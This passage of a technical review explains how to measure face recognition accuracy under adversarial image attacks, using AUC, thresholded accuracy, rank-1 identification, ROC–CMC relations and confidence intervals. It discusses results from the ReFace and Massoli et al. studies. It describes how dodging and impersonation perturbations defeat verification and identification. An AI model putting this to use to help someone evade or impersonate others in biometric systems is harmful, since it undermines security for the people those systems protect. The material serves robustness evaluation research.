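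The apparent size of the effect also depends on whether it is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. TMR falls by 51 percentage points at the equal-error threshold, 63 at an FMR of 1% and only 32 at 0.01%, because a strict system has fewer correct matches to lose. For impersonation, the 2.7% success rate at an FMR of 0.01% is low, but it is about 270 times the rate for ordinary impostors, while the 56% at the equal-error threshold is only 11 times. An operator who chose a strict threshold to keep strangers out may care more about the 270-fold increase.

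Accuracy is not much use at strict thresholds. At an FMR of 0.01%, the example's clean accuracy is only 67%, and dodging lowers it to 51%. Most of the clean errors are rejected genuine pairs that the operator had already decided to tolerate. This is one reason why many researchers report TMR at a fixed FMR instead. (The example is also a weak system by current standards, and a good modern network would accept far more than a third of genuine pairs at this FMR.)

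Strict thresholds need far more impostor pairs to test. LFW's ten folds contain 3,000 such pairs, so at an FMR of 0.01% only 0.3 false matches are expected, which is too few to set the threshold reliably. Equal-error thresholds are popular partly because they can be found with a modest dataset.

### The attacks in a 2019 detection study

In an early example, *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of attack. They mainly studied how to detect altered images, but they also measured how well those images fooled verification. Their network had a clean AUC of 99.03%, nearly the same as the running example's, and they used their network's equal-error threshold, a cosine of 0.448.

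They compared two methods of altering photographs. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that makes a classifier mislabel the face. What they call a deep features attack moves the photograph's embedding towards that of a photograph of someone else. Each attack has a targeted version, which aims at one chosen person, and an untargeted version, which stops as soon as the system mistakes the face for anyone else's. The results below use a limit of 5 brightness steps per pixel for the deep features attack.

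| Attack | Impostor pairs accepted, before and after | Genuine pairs rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deep features, targeted | 4.0%, 92.8% | 5.4%, 18.9% |
| Deep features, untargeted | 19.9%, 81.5% | 4.1%, 9.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 50.5%, 34.9% | 4.0%, 17.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 8.0%, 9.3% | 4.0%, 6.2% |

The targeted deep features attack was very effective for impersonation, with 92.8% of impostor pairs accepted, but fairly weak for dodging, with only 18.9% of genuine pairs rejected. Doubling the pixel limit to 10 steps hardly changed the impersonation result and raised the share of genuine pairs rejected only to 26.2%. A lenient threshold would produce a difference in this direction, since a stricter one would lower the first rate and raise the second, or leave them unchanged. But the threshold is probably not the whole explanation, because the attack's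 objective is to move an embedding towards a particular person, which doesn't require moving it far from the person in the photograph.

Massoli and colleagues used altered images that the system under attack had already assigned to the wrong person. For the deep features attacks, this meant that the image's embedding was closer to another person's average embedding than to that of the person shown. Even so, about nine in ten of the dodging (untargeted) images still matched another photograph of the right person at the equal-error threshold. An image can match someone else best and still score above the threshold with the right person, so an attack can succeed against identification and mostly fail against verification.

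The acceptance rates before the attacks also matter. At an equal-error threshold, the system should accept ordinary impostor pairs at about the same rate as it rejects genuine pairs, and 4.0% fits that. But it accepted 19.9% of the impostor pairs for the untargeted deep features attack before any image was altered. An untargeted attack tends to end at the identity that is easiest to reach, so these pairs probably contained people whose faces the network already represented as similar. For the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, the system accepted 50.5% of the impostor pairs at the start, and the attack lowered that rate. Massoli and colleagues call this attack's behaviour unpredictable, but pairs accepted half the time before the attack were clearly not typical, so the result reveals little about how the attack would affect ordinary strangers.

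An operator would have to detect altered photographs before applying a separate threshold to them. Massoli and colleagues built detectors that track how an image's representation changes from layer to layer inside the network, and trained them only on attacks against classifiers. Against the deep features attack, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.98 for targeted images but only 0.70 for untargeted ones. An operator might be able to single out most of the targeted images, but catching most of the untargeted ones would also mean flagging many ordinary photographs.

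## Rank-1 identification over random galleries

Rank-1 accuracy needs no threshold, but it depends on who else is in the gallery, so researchers can average it over many galleries drawn at random.

### Drawing the galleries

Take a dataset with M people and at least two photographs of each. For galleries of m people, the test has five steps:

1. Draw m of the M people at random, without drawing anybody twice.
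2. Enrol one photograph of each.
3. Search the gallery with a different photograph of each, which makes m searches.
4. Count the searches in which the right person scores highest.
5. Repeat with new random galleries, and divide all the correct searches by all the searches.

Hussain and colleagues alter only the probes. They draw 1,000 galleries of 100 people each, for a total of 100,000 searches. Any result has to be reported with the gallery size, m, because rank-1 accuracy falls as galleries grow. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier research that consistently found this decline.

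Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, describe three rules for tied scores: the right person gets the best of the tied ranks, the worst, or the average. A broken system that gave every comparison the same score would be 100% accurate under the first rule. The Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 used the average, while *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) counts ties against the right person. The choice rarely matters on ordinary photographs, but it could matter a great deal if an attack made the network produce nearly constant scores.

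Researchers draw galleries at random because the result on a single gallery depends on who happens to be in it. Somebody with a close lookalike in the dataset may be easy to find when the lookalike is left out and impossible to find otherwise. In *Computational and Performance Aspects of PCA-Based Face Recognition Algorithms* (2001), Moon and Phillips tested algorithms on 100 random galleries of the same size and concluded that two algorithms had to differ by about 10% before one could tell them apart. Averaging over many galleries removes most of this variation. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), for example, averages each of its points over 30 random draws.

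Averaging over random galleries can't make up for the limits of the dataset. If the dataset contains only celebrities in professional photographs, so does every random gallery. A real gallery might also contain more lookalikes than a random one, for instance if most people in it are of similar age and from the same region.

The average describes a typical gallery, but an operator usually has one particular gallery. Phillips and colleagues measured how much verification results varied across twelve galleries, each with 3,000 different people. They point out that using more galleries would have measured this variation more accurately but would not have reduced it, because populations really do differ. Reporting the spread between galleries as well as the average is therefore useful.

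### The right person is always there

In this test, called closed-set identification, every probe shows someone in the gallery, and the system always returns its top candidate, however low the score. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the closed-set question, "whose face is this?", from the open-set question, "do we know this face?" They treat the closed-set test as a special case of the open-set test with a threshold of minus infinity.

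Random guessing would be right in 1 search out of m, or 1% of the time with 100 people. An accuracy of 16% under attack is therefore still 16 times better than chance, though it may look like a collapse. An attack can also push rank-1 accuracy below the 1% expected by chance, just as it can push AUC below 0.5.

Because the system can't return "no match", every failed search names the wrong person. This may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid recognition, but it matters to the person named. A real system with a minimum score might have returned no name.

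The assumption that the person is in the gallery is often false. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification*, criticize it in the related task of finding a person in footage from several cameras, because investigators often search for a suspect who may not appear in the footage. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) uses agreement between several networks on the top candidate as a sign that the person is enrolled. The closed-set test can still reasonably measure whether an attack hides an enrolled person, but it does not measure the accuracy of a system that must also handle people who are not enrolled.

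### Averaging over every possible gallery

The average rank-1 accuracy over all galleries can be calculated without drawing any. Suppose each person has one fixed gallery image and one fixed probe, and every probe is scored against all M gallery images. For each probe, let r be the number of other people whose gallery images score higher than the correct person's. The correct person ranks first in a random gallery only if none of these r people are in that gallery.

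The right person takes one place in the gallery, and the other m − 1 places go to people drawn from the remaining M − 1. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, then

chance of rank 1 = C(M − 1 − r, m − 1) / C(M − 1, m − 1)

The denominator counts the possible galleries that include the right person, and the numerator counts those without a rival. With five people in the dataset, three in the gallery and one rival, there are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to fill the other two places. Three of them leave out the rival, so the chance of a correct rank-1 identification is 50%.

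When M = 250 and m = 100, the gallery includes 99 of the other 249 people and leaves out 150, so the chance that a single rival is absent is 150/249, or about 60%. The chance that two rivals are both absent is 150/249 × 149/248, or about 36%. Each additional rival multiplies the chance by slightly less than 0.6, so it falls to about 8% with five rivals and 0.6% with ten. Averaging these chances over all 250 probes gives the expected rank-1 accuracy over random galleries.

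Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derive an equivalent formula for classifiers in general. They note that the accuracy on one random subset is an unbiased estimate (right on average), but averaging over all subsets gives a better one. In the example there are more than 10⁷¹ possible galleries, yet the calculation needs only the 250 × 250 = 62,500 scores. It also gives the same answer every time, whereas results from random draws vary slightly.

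The formula requires that the order of two people's scores doesn't depend on who else is in the gallery. Cosine scores meet this condition. So do scores normalized by subtracting the probe's average score over the gallery and dividing by the standard deviation, because this changes all of a probe's scores in the same way and keeps their order. Normalization can still change verification results, which compare scores from different probes with one threshold. If people have several photographs, researchers can pick a gallery image and a probe for each person at random, apply the formula, and average over many picks.

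Zheng and colleagues get their unbiased estimate by assuming that the people in the dataset are an independent random sample from some population. They acknowledge that this is only approximately true, since people are often selected partly by hand. The formula is exact for the dataset, but that doesn't establish how well the result applies to other people.

### How much 100,000 searches can show

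If a test of 100,000 searches has a rank-1 accuracy of 84%, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1 percentage points. This would be right if every search involved new people. But if the galleries come from 250 people, each person is in about 400 of the 1,000 galleries, and two galleries have about 40 people in common on average. With fixed images, the searches look up 10 million scores, but only 62,500 of them are different. Much of the test consists of repeating the same comparisons.

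Using 250 instead of 100,000 as the sample size gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The rough 95% interval around 84% is then about 79% to 89%, compared with 83.8% to 84.2% for the naive calculation. Drawing ten times as many galleries would make the naive interval about three times narrower but add hardly any new information.

The figure of 2.3 points is only a guide. It is calculated as if each person were either always or never recognized, but many people will be recognized in some galleries and not in others, which reduces the uncertainty. However, a single person who resembles many others can cause many searches to fail at once, which increases it.

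Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, analyse the same problem for verification. For G people, the variance of the measured FMR is approximately

(2/G²) × V + (4/G) × K

where V is the variance of the result for one pair of people and K is the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a person. The first term is small in a large dataset, so the second usually dominates. The number of impostor pairs grows with the square of the number of people, but the uncertainty shrinks only as fast as it would for G independent observations.

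Ignoring this can make equally good systems look different. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two algorithms, both with a true FMR of 10%, on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six methods they compared gave intervals that could have led a researcher to conclude that one was worse.

One of those three, a common way of resampling by person, draws people at random with replacement and includes every comparison that involves someone drawn. Its intervals for FMR are too narrow because the other person in each comparison can still be anyone in the original dataset. The equivalent mistake for rank-1 accuracy would be to resample the people searched for but not the pool of rivals.

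A better method, the double-or-nothing bootstrap, gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random and weights each comparison by the product of the two people's weights. This amounts to recalculating the error rate on a random half of the people many times to see how much it varies. Fogliato and colleagues did not test it on rank-1 accuracy, but it should work there too. With 250 people, one would pick 125 at random, count each probe's rivals among those 125 only, apply the exact formula with M = 125, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error. The estimate will probably be somewhat too large, because galleries of 100 use up most of a pool of 125.

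Calculating clean and attacked accuracy on the same halves also gives a standard error for the drop between them. This standard error is usually smaller than it would be if the two tests used different people, because someone with several lookalikes is hard to identify in both tests.

Resampling can't measure uncertainty when an attack succeeds completely. If the system identifies none of the 250 people, its accuracy is also zero in every resampled half, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For error rates near 0, Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval adjusted for dependence, which still has a width above zero in this case. For 0 correct identifications among 250 independent people, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.5%, so the true accuracy could be slightly above the 1% expected from guessing.

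### Near misses and complete failures

In a single gallery, rank-1 accuracy is the same whether the correct person ranks second or last. If one attack on a gallery of 100 moves the correct person to second place in every search, and another moves them to 100th, rank-1 accuracy is 0% in both cases. But an investigator who looked through the top ten candidates could still find everyone after the first attack and no one after the second.

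Rank-k accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person is among the top k results. Phillips and colleagues mention 5, 10 and 20 as common choices of k. A cumulative match characteristic (CMC) curve plots this accuracy for every k.

Random galleries give some credit for near misses even at rank 1, because a person with only one rival in the dataset still comes first whenever that rival is left out. The exact method extends to other ranks. The right person is in the top k if fewer than k rivals are in the gallery, which has probability

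Σ C(r, j) × C(M − 1 − r, m − 1 − j) / C(M − 1, m − 1), summed over j = 0 to k − 1

Here j is the number of rivals in the gallery. With 250 people and galleries of 100, this gives:

| Rivals in the dataset | Rank 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| 125 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
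| 249 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rank-1 accuracy falls sharply with the first few rivals and then barely changes. An attack that gave everyone ten rivals would produce almost the same rank-1 accuracy as one that gave everyone 249, although the first would leave every correct person in the top ten. Once an attack has reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, researchers who report only rank 1 therefore can't show whether a stronger attack does much more damage.

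Rank-50 accuracy is too lenient to describe a useful search of 100 people, but it can show how the system has failed. Random scores would put the right person in the top k of a gallery of m people in k/m of searches. When m is 100, this is 10% for the top ten and 50% for the top 50. A rank-50 accuracy of about 50% therefore roughly corresponds to an AUC of 0.5, and a much lower figure means that the attack has partly reversed the order of the scores.

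The value of a high rank-10 accuracy depends on who uses the results. Software that automatically tags the top candidate gains nothing from a correct answer in fourth place. An investigator may benefit from it, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a ranked list doesn't indicate which entry is the true match, so the investigator still has to recognize the person by eye. Rank-10 accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how often a search that shows ten candidates can succeed. A fixed k also becomes stricter as the gallery grows, since ten candidates are a tenth of a gallery of 100 but a thousandth of a gallery of 10,000. Phillips and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against rank as a percentage of the gallery, which shows, for example, how often the right person is in the top 10%.

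## How far one measure predicts another

AUC, accuracy at a threshold set on clean images, and rank-1 accuracy are all calculated from the same genuine and impostor scores. Under two simplifying assumptions, the ROC curve determines rank-1 accuracy for a gallery of any size. A large gap between the measures may, under these assumptions, result only from how they are calculated. But real scores meet the assumptions only roughly, and some attacks violate them completely.

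### From the ROC curve to rank-1 accuracy

Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *The Relation between the ROC Curve and the CMC*, derived the connection by treating the right person's score in each search as a "virtual threshold" for everyone else. Suppose that this score is x. The right person ranks first if none of the other m − 1 people in the gallery scores higher. The chance that any one of them does is FMR(x), the false match rate at a threshold of x. If the scores are independent, the chance that nobody does is [1 − FMR(x)]^(m − 1). Averaging this over all genuine scores, whose density is f(x), gives

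rank-1 accuracy = ∫ f(x) [1 − FMR(x)]^(m − 1) dx

In the running example, the FMR is 1% at a score of 2.33. A genuine score of 2.33 therefore exceeds one stranger's score 99% of the time, but it exceeds the scores of all 99 strangers in a gallery of 100 only 37% of the time (0.99⁹⁹). Bolle and colleagues give a similar formula for every other rank, so the ROC curve determines the whole CMC curve.

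When m = 2, the power is 1 and the formula gives the chance that a random genuine score beats a random impostor score, which is the AUC. AUC is therefore the rank-1 accuracy of a search through a gallery of two. Johnson and Bobick (2002) had already connected AUC with identification in another way. In *Relationship between identification metrics*, they showed that a simple transformation turns "expected confusion", a measure used to predict how well a set of features will narrow down identity in a large population, into 1 − AUC.

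For the running example, 1 − FMR(x) is Φ(x), and f is a bell curve centred on 3.29 before the attack and 1.5 after it. Numerical integration gives these accuracies:

| People in the gallery | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the AUC) | 99% | 86% | 14% |
| 10 | 94% | 51% | 46% |
| 100 | 77% | 18% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 5% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1.2% | 96% |

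Every row describes the same attack on the same network. One paper could report that AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and another that rank-1 accuracy fell from 77% to 18%, and both would be describing the same result.

Rewriting the formula in terms of the ROC curve shows why the two look so different. If u stands for the false match rate, integration by parts gives

rank-1 accuracy = ∫ TMR(u) × (m − 1)(1 − u)^(m − 2) du, for u from 0 to 1

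Rank-1 accuracy is a weighted area under the ROC curve, with weights that depend on the size of the gallery. For a gallery of two, all false match rates have a weight of 1, and the result is ordinary AUC. For a gallery of 100, 63% of the weight is on false match rates below 1%, and more than 99% is on rates below 5%. Rank-1 accuracy with a gallery of 100 therefore depends very little on the high false match rates that no operator would use, which are the rates that inflate AUC.

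The average FMR under these weights is 1/m, so rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of m should be close to the TMR at an FMR of 1/m. The running example fits this. At an FMR of 1%, the TMR is 83% on clean images and 20% on attacked ones, while rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of 100 is 77% and 18%. At an FMR of 0.1%, the TMR is 58% and 6%, while rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of 1,000 is 52% and 5%. A closed-set search is roughly a verification test at a strict threshold, which gets stricter as the gallery grows.

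Even when both assumptions hold, AUC alone doesn't determine rank-1 accuracy, because ROC curves with different shapes can have the same area. If an attack reduces half of the genuine scores to the level of impostor scores and leaves the other half unchanged, AUC falls to 0.745 and rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of 100 falls to 39%. If an attack instead lowers every genuine score equally until AUC reaches 0.745, rank-1 accuracy falls to 7%. The formula predicts both accuracies correctly when it is applied to the whole ROC curve.

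The spread of genuine scores matters for the same reason. When genuine scores vary little, Bolle and colleagues suggest putting the average genuine score into [1 − FMR(x)]^(m − 1) instead of computing the integral. In the running example, this would predict rank-1 accuracy of 95% on clean images and 0.1% on attacked ones, instead of 77% and 18%. An attacked probe with an average genuine score has almost no chance of a correct match, so nearly all the correct matches under attack come from the minority of probes whose genuine scores are still unusually high.

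### What larger galleries do

The decline in the table also appears in measured results. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* reports that rank-1 accuracy on synthetic data fell from about 58% with 1,000 people to below 15% with 64,000. Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. The pattern was similar for real faces, using FaceNet embeddings of police mug shots and galleries of 1,000 to 10,000 people. The equal error rate and the rest of the ROC curve hardly changed. Adding people to a test adds more scores from the same distributions, so there is no reason for the curve to shift.

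A straight line can only be an approximation, since accuracy can't fall below zero. In the running example, clean accuracy drops by about 25 points as the number of people grows from 100 to 1,000, by 22 from 1,000 to 10,000, and by 15 from 10,000 to 100,000.

Gallery size can therefore change how severe the same attack looks. The attack in the table removes 46% of the correct answers with ten people in the gallery and 91% with 1,000. In percentage points, however, the loss is largest at 100 people (59 points). Grother and colleagues describe the dependence on gallery size as a drawback of the CMC curve, so they also plotted accuracy at a fixed rank against gallery size. Plotting both clean and attacked images this way would let readers find the damage at the gallery size they care about.

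### Scores that depend on the probe

The formula assumes that the scores in a search are independent and that everyone shares the same two distributions. Bolle and colleagues compared its predictions with a measured CMC curve and found that they differed by at most about two percent. They concluded that the CMC curve offers no information beyond the verification error rates. But both curves were above 94%, so a two-point difference could be a third or more of all the errors.

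In *Predicting Performance in Large-Scale Identification Systems by Score Resampling*, Tulyakov and Govindaraju (2012) give a simple example of how independence can fail. Each search produces one genuine score and one impostor score, and the distributions of the two overlap. If the scores are independent, the impostor sometimes ranks first. If the impostor score is always exactly 1 lower than the genuine score in the same search, the right person always ranks first. The distributions are the same in both cases, so the ROC curve is too.

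They then measured how much this matters for two face recognition systems, using scores published by NIST and galleries of 2,991 people. They shuffled the impostor scores between searches, which makes the scores independent without changing their overall distributions. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 81.1% to 73.8% for one system and from 77.4% to 66.9% for the other. The formula assumes independent scores, so it would have underestimated the real accuracy by about 7 and 11 points. Tulyakov and Govindaraju explain that genuine and impostor scores in the same search tend to rise and fall together, probably because of factors such as the quality of the probe.

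One remedy is to normalize the scores of each search by their average and standard deviation before applying the formula, which doesn't change the ranks. This improved the prediction for the first system to 81.8%, which is almost exactly right. The prediction for the second system got worse, at 60.2% when the true value was 77.4%, so the dependence between that system's scores must involve more than a shift and rescaling of the scores in each search.

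Having too few impostor scores causes the opposite error. With only 100, a genuine score that beats 99 appears to have an FMR of 1%, so its predicted chance of ranking first, 0.99²⁹⁹⁰, is practically zero. A genuine score that beats all 100 appears to have an FMR of 0 and counts as a certain success. The formula then returns roughly the accuracy for a gallery of 100, whatever gallery size one enters. Tulyakov and Govindaraju estimate that a reliable prediction needs about 30 times as many impostor scores as there are people in the gallery. They also warn that the two errors can cancel, so a prediction may be right by accident.

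### Sheep, goats and lambs

The other assumption, that everyone shares the same distributions, fails because some people are harder to recognize than others. *Relating ROC and CMC Curves* (Ross, 2016) describes experiments by Ross and Brian DeCann that isolate this effect. The experiments use a traditional classification that names types of people after animals. Sheep are easy to recognize and seldom confused with others, goats often fail to match themselves, and lambs are easy to mistake for someone else.

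DeCann and Ross reassigned all the genuine and impostor scores from a real test to "virtual" people. A virtual goat received low genuine scores, for instance, and virtual lambs received high impostor scores. They didn't add, remove or change any scores, so the ROC curve stayed the same. They did this for a face dataset of 240 people and a dataset of 124 people recognized by their gait, and summarized each CMC curve with a weighted measure.

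| Sheep | Goats | Lambs | CMC measure, gait | CMC measure, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 82% | 10% | 8% | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 26% | 24% | 0.915 | 0.997 |
| 15% | 10% | 75% | 0.800 | 0.997 |

AUC was 0.980 for gait and 0.999 for faces in every row. In another demonstration, Ross shows that the same ROC curve can go with a rank-1 accuracy of either 82% or 55%, depending on how the scores are distributed among people. An earlier paper by the pair, *Can a “poor” verification system be a “good” identification system?* (2012), used synthetic scores to show that a system can be good at verification and poor at identification, or the reverse.

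The face results barely changed because an AUC of 0.999 leaves very little overlap between genuine and impostor scores to redistribute. An attack that lowers AUC to 0.9 creates much more overlap, and how the overlapping scores are distributed among people could then matter as much for faces as it did for gait.

### Restoring the relation

Veldhuis and Raja (2023), in *On the Relation Between ROC and CMC*, correct the formula by giving each person their own genuine and impostor distributions. The relation then holds for each person separately, and for a whole gallery if one averages the individual ROC curves by taking everyone's TMR at the same false match rate. The usual ROC curve applies one threshold to everybody, which gives lambs a higher false match rate than sheep. Veldhuis and Raja attribute the discrepancies in earlier work to the difference between these two curves and to differences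 between individuals.

Counting rivals treats each probe separately, so a probe with r rivals among the other M − 1 people has its own false match rate of r/(M − 1) at its genuine score. The method therefore gives the exact average over random galleries whether rivals are spread evenly over the probes or concentrated on a few. Researchers who have the full table of scores should use this method and keep the formula for explaining the result.

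Veldhuis and Raja also prove that the CMC curve approaches the averaged ROC curve as the gallery grows, if rank is plotted as a fraction of gallery size. In the running example, the attacked TMR is 44% at an FMR of 5%, so in a very large gallery the right person would be in the top 5% of results in about 44% of searches. That figure would stay about the same if the gallery doubled, but rank-1 accuracy would keep falling.

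In *On Performance Statistics for Biometric Systems*, Phillips (1999) had earlier described a "duality" between verification and identification that reverses the roles of gallery and probes and maps the axes of the ROC and CMC curves onto each other. He proved that, under this mapping, the ROC curve is a lower bound for the CMC curve and that no better bound is possible in general. He used the result to describe the effect of gallery size and checked it on a simple algorithm from FERET, an early American face recognition test.

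A cruder bound follows from counting, and needs neither independence nor identical distributions. At any threshold, a search is sure to succeed if the right person scores above the threshold and no impostor does. The share of searches with at least one false match can't exceed the average number of false matches per search, which is (m − 1) × FMR. So, at every threshold,

rank-1 accuracy ≥ TMR − (m − 1) × FMR

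At an FMR of 0.1%, the clean running example has a TMR of 58%. In a gallery of 100, its rank-1 accuracy must therefore be at least 58% − 9.9% = 48%, however the scores depend on each other. If the scores are independent, rank-1 accuracy is 77%, so dependence between them could lower it by at most about 29 percentage points.

### Attacks that leave the ranking alone

An attack can defeat a fixed threshold completely without changing a single rank. Suppose the attacker replaces the probe's embedding a, scaled to length 1, with

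a′ = 0.5a + 0.866n

where n also has length 1 and is at right angles to a and to every embedding in the gallery. The new embedding has length 1 too, since 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. Because n contributes nothing to the cosines, every score in the search halves and rank-1 accuracy is still 77%.

Verification performance drops much more. With the illustrative cosines used earlier (impostor scores averaging 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1), the clean threshold is about 0.21 and clean genuine scores average 0.38. Halving the genuine scores lowers their average to 0.19 and the TMR from 95% to 31%. If the attacker turned the embedding far enough to cut the scores to a third of their clean values, the TMR would be 0.4%.

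AUC again depends on which pairs contain altered probes. It remains 0.99 if both genuine and impostor pairs contain them, and falls to about 0.89 if only genuine pairs do. Neither number gives the accuracy at the clean threshold, because an ROC curve does not show which threshold produced each point. If an attack leaves the impostor scores unchanged, however, the clean threshold keeps its old false match rate, so one can read the new TMR off the attacked curve at that rate.

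The attack is idealized. FaceNet embeddings have 128 dimensions, so a gallery of 100 people leaves some directions orthogonal to every embedding, but a gallery of several hundred would normally leave none. A random direction is a poor substitute because its cosine with each gallery image would typically be about 0.09, positive or negative, which is larger than the differences between the halved impostor scores. With the same illustrative cosines, using a random direction would lower rank-1 accuracy to roughly 26%.

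A second thought experiment makes rank-1 accuracy disagree with both of the other measures. Suppose an attack works on only half of the probes, but lowers every score of those probes by 3.29, whoever is in the gallery image. Ranks within each search stay the same, so rank-1 accuracy is still 77%. To find the AUC, one compares genuine and impostor scores from both halves:

| Genuine score from | Impostor score from | Chance that the genuine score is higher |
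|---|---|---|
| Unaffected probe | Unaffected probe | 0.99 |
| Unaffected probe | Affected probe | 1.00 |
| Affected probe | Unaffected probe | 0.50 |
| Affected probe | Affected probe | 0.99 |

The first attack produces an average AUC of 0.87. A second attack, which lowers all the genuine scores by 1.70 and leaves the impostor scores unchanged, also produces an AUC of 0.87, but rank-1 accuracy under it is 20%. Accuracy at the clean threshold is also similar for the two attacks, at 74% for the first and 71% for the second.

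In the first attack, the altered images still contain nearly all the information needed to identify the person. A system could restore AUC to 0.99 by comparing each probe with a fixed set of other people's photographs and subtracting the average score. The drawback of this kind of normalization, as Grother and colleagues point out, is that every verification becomes a search of a gallery. The second attack removes much of the information, and no adjustment of the scores can recover it.

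### Comparing predicted and measured accuracy

Researchers can use the formula to predict rank-1 accuracy from the pooled attacked scores, then compare the prediction with the accuracy they measure. The table shows this comparison for galleries of 100 and adds an impersonation attack. In that attack, the altered probe scores higher with one chosen victim than any genuine pair does, while its other scores stay the same. The impostor pairs include every wrong comparison made in the searches.

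| Attack | AUC | Accuracy at the clean threshold | Rank-1, predicted | Rank-1, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| All genuine scores fall by 1.70 | 0.87 | 71% | 20% | 20% |
| All scores of half the probes fall by 3.29 | 0.87 | 74% | 42% | 77% |
| One victim outscores everyone in each search | 0.98 | 95% | 28% | 0% |

The uniform fall in genuine scores looks much worse by rank-1 accuracy than by AUC, but only because the two measures are calculated differently. The rank-1 accuracy predicted from the ROC curve matches the measured value, so the rank-1 test adds no information beyond the curve.

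The other two disagreements indicate how the attack changed the scores. If rank-1 accuracy is well above the prediction, the scores of each altered probe probably fell together, and the system can still tell people apart. A result well below the prediction suggests that each probe now has a few very high impostor scores. The impersonation attack, for example, changes only 1 impostor score in 99, so AUC and accuracy barely change, yet every search returns the wrong person.

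For real systems, this comparison needs a baseline from unattacked images, because the formula can be wrong even without an attack. Tulyakov and Govindaraju's two face systems scored 7 and 11 points above the independent prediction on ordinary photographs. A gap of 10 points on attacked images would therefore mean little by itself, but an increase from 10 points to 35 would be good evidence that the attack had shifted whole searches.

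## One attack under three measures: the ReFace results

*ReFace* reports AUC, accuracy at a clean threshold and rank-1 accuracy for the same attacks on the same networks, so its results show how far the three measures disagree on real scores. The results are dated as evidence of how robust face recognition is today. Hussain and colleagues posted the preprint in 2022 and presented a peer-reviewed version in Porto in June 2023, and the network designs and training methods are from 2014 to 2017. Researchers still cite the preprint, for example in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026).

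The paper's first author later reprinted the main table in a doctoral dissertation, *Robust and Efficient Deep Learning for Multimedia Generation and Recognition* (Hussain, 2023), and added networks trained with ArcFace, a newer method. The dissertation's PDF also contains part of the evaluation log, as text hidden beneath the table. The log gives separate results for networks that the table averages together, which helps explain two oddities in the table.

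### How the test worked

Hussain and colleagues used photographs from VGGFace2, a collection of 3.31 million images of 9,131 people. They trained the recognition networks on its training set. They split the remaining 500 people into two halves, trained the attack on one half and tested it on the other. The attack is a neural network that computes the altered photograph in a single pass, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03.

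ReFace tested verification on 917,692 pairs, half genuine and half impostor, using the clean thresholds described earlier. For identification, it searched 1,000 random galleries of 100 people each.

The ReFace researchers skipped face detection and cropping and used the crops supplied with the dataset. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often overlook these steps when they attack systems whose inner workings they can't see.

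Hussain and colleagues report far fewer genuine pairs than their description implies. They describe the genuine pairs as all possible pairs of different images of the same person. The test half has 84,443 images of about 250 people, or about 338 each, which would make more than 14 million genuine pairs. The reported total includes only 458,846 genuine pairs, about as many as 61 images per person would give. They must have used a subset of the images or of the pairs. This shouldn't bias the results if they chose the subset at random, and the number of people limits the precision of the test far more than the number of pairs.

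The ReFace paper also doesn't specify which half of the 500 people supplied the thresholds. If both halves did, the thresholds were partly based on the people used in the test, though with this many pairs the effect should be small.

### The results

In the network names, RN and IN stand for the ResNet and Inception designs, and SF and DID stand for the SphereFace and DeepID training methods. The number at the end is the number of networks in the set, and results for a set are averages over its members. Each attack has the name of the network or set that Hussain and colleagues trained it on.

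| Attack | Tested on | AUC | Accuracy | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | RN-SF-1 | 0.99 | 95.2% | 84.4% |
| RN-SF-1 | RN-SF-1 | 0.03 | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| RN-SF-6 | RN-SF-1 | 0.06 | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| IN-SF-4 | RN-SF-1 | 0.37 | 50.8% | 2.2% |
| None | RN-DID-1 | 0.98 | 93.3% | 78.0% |
| RN-SF-1 | RN-DID-1 | 0.59 | 59.3% | 12.6% |
| None | IN-SF-1 | 0.99 | 94.4% | 78.5% |
| RN-SF-1 | IN-SF-1 | 0.87 | 67.9% | 43.5% |
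| RN-DID-1 | IN-SF-1 | 0.88 | 82.3% | 43.1% |
| None | RN-SF-6 | 0.99 | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| RN-SF-1 | RN-SF-6 | 0.59 | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| RN-DID-1 | RN-SF-6 | 0.64 | 64.4% | 17.4% |

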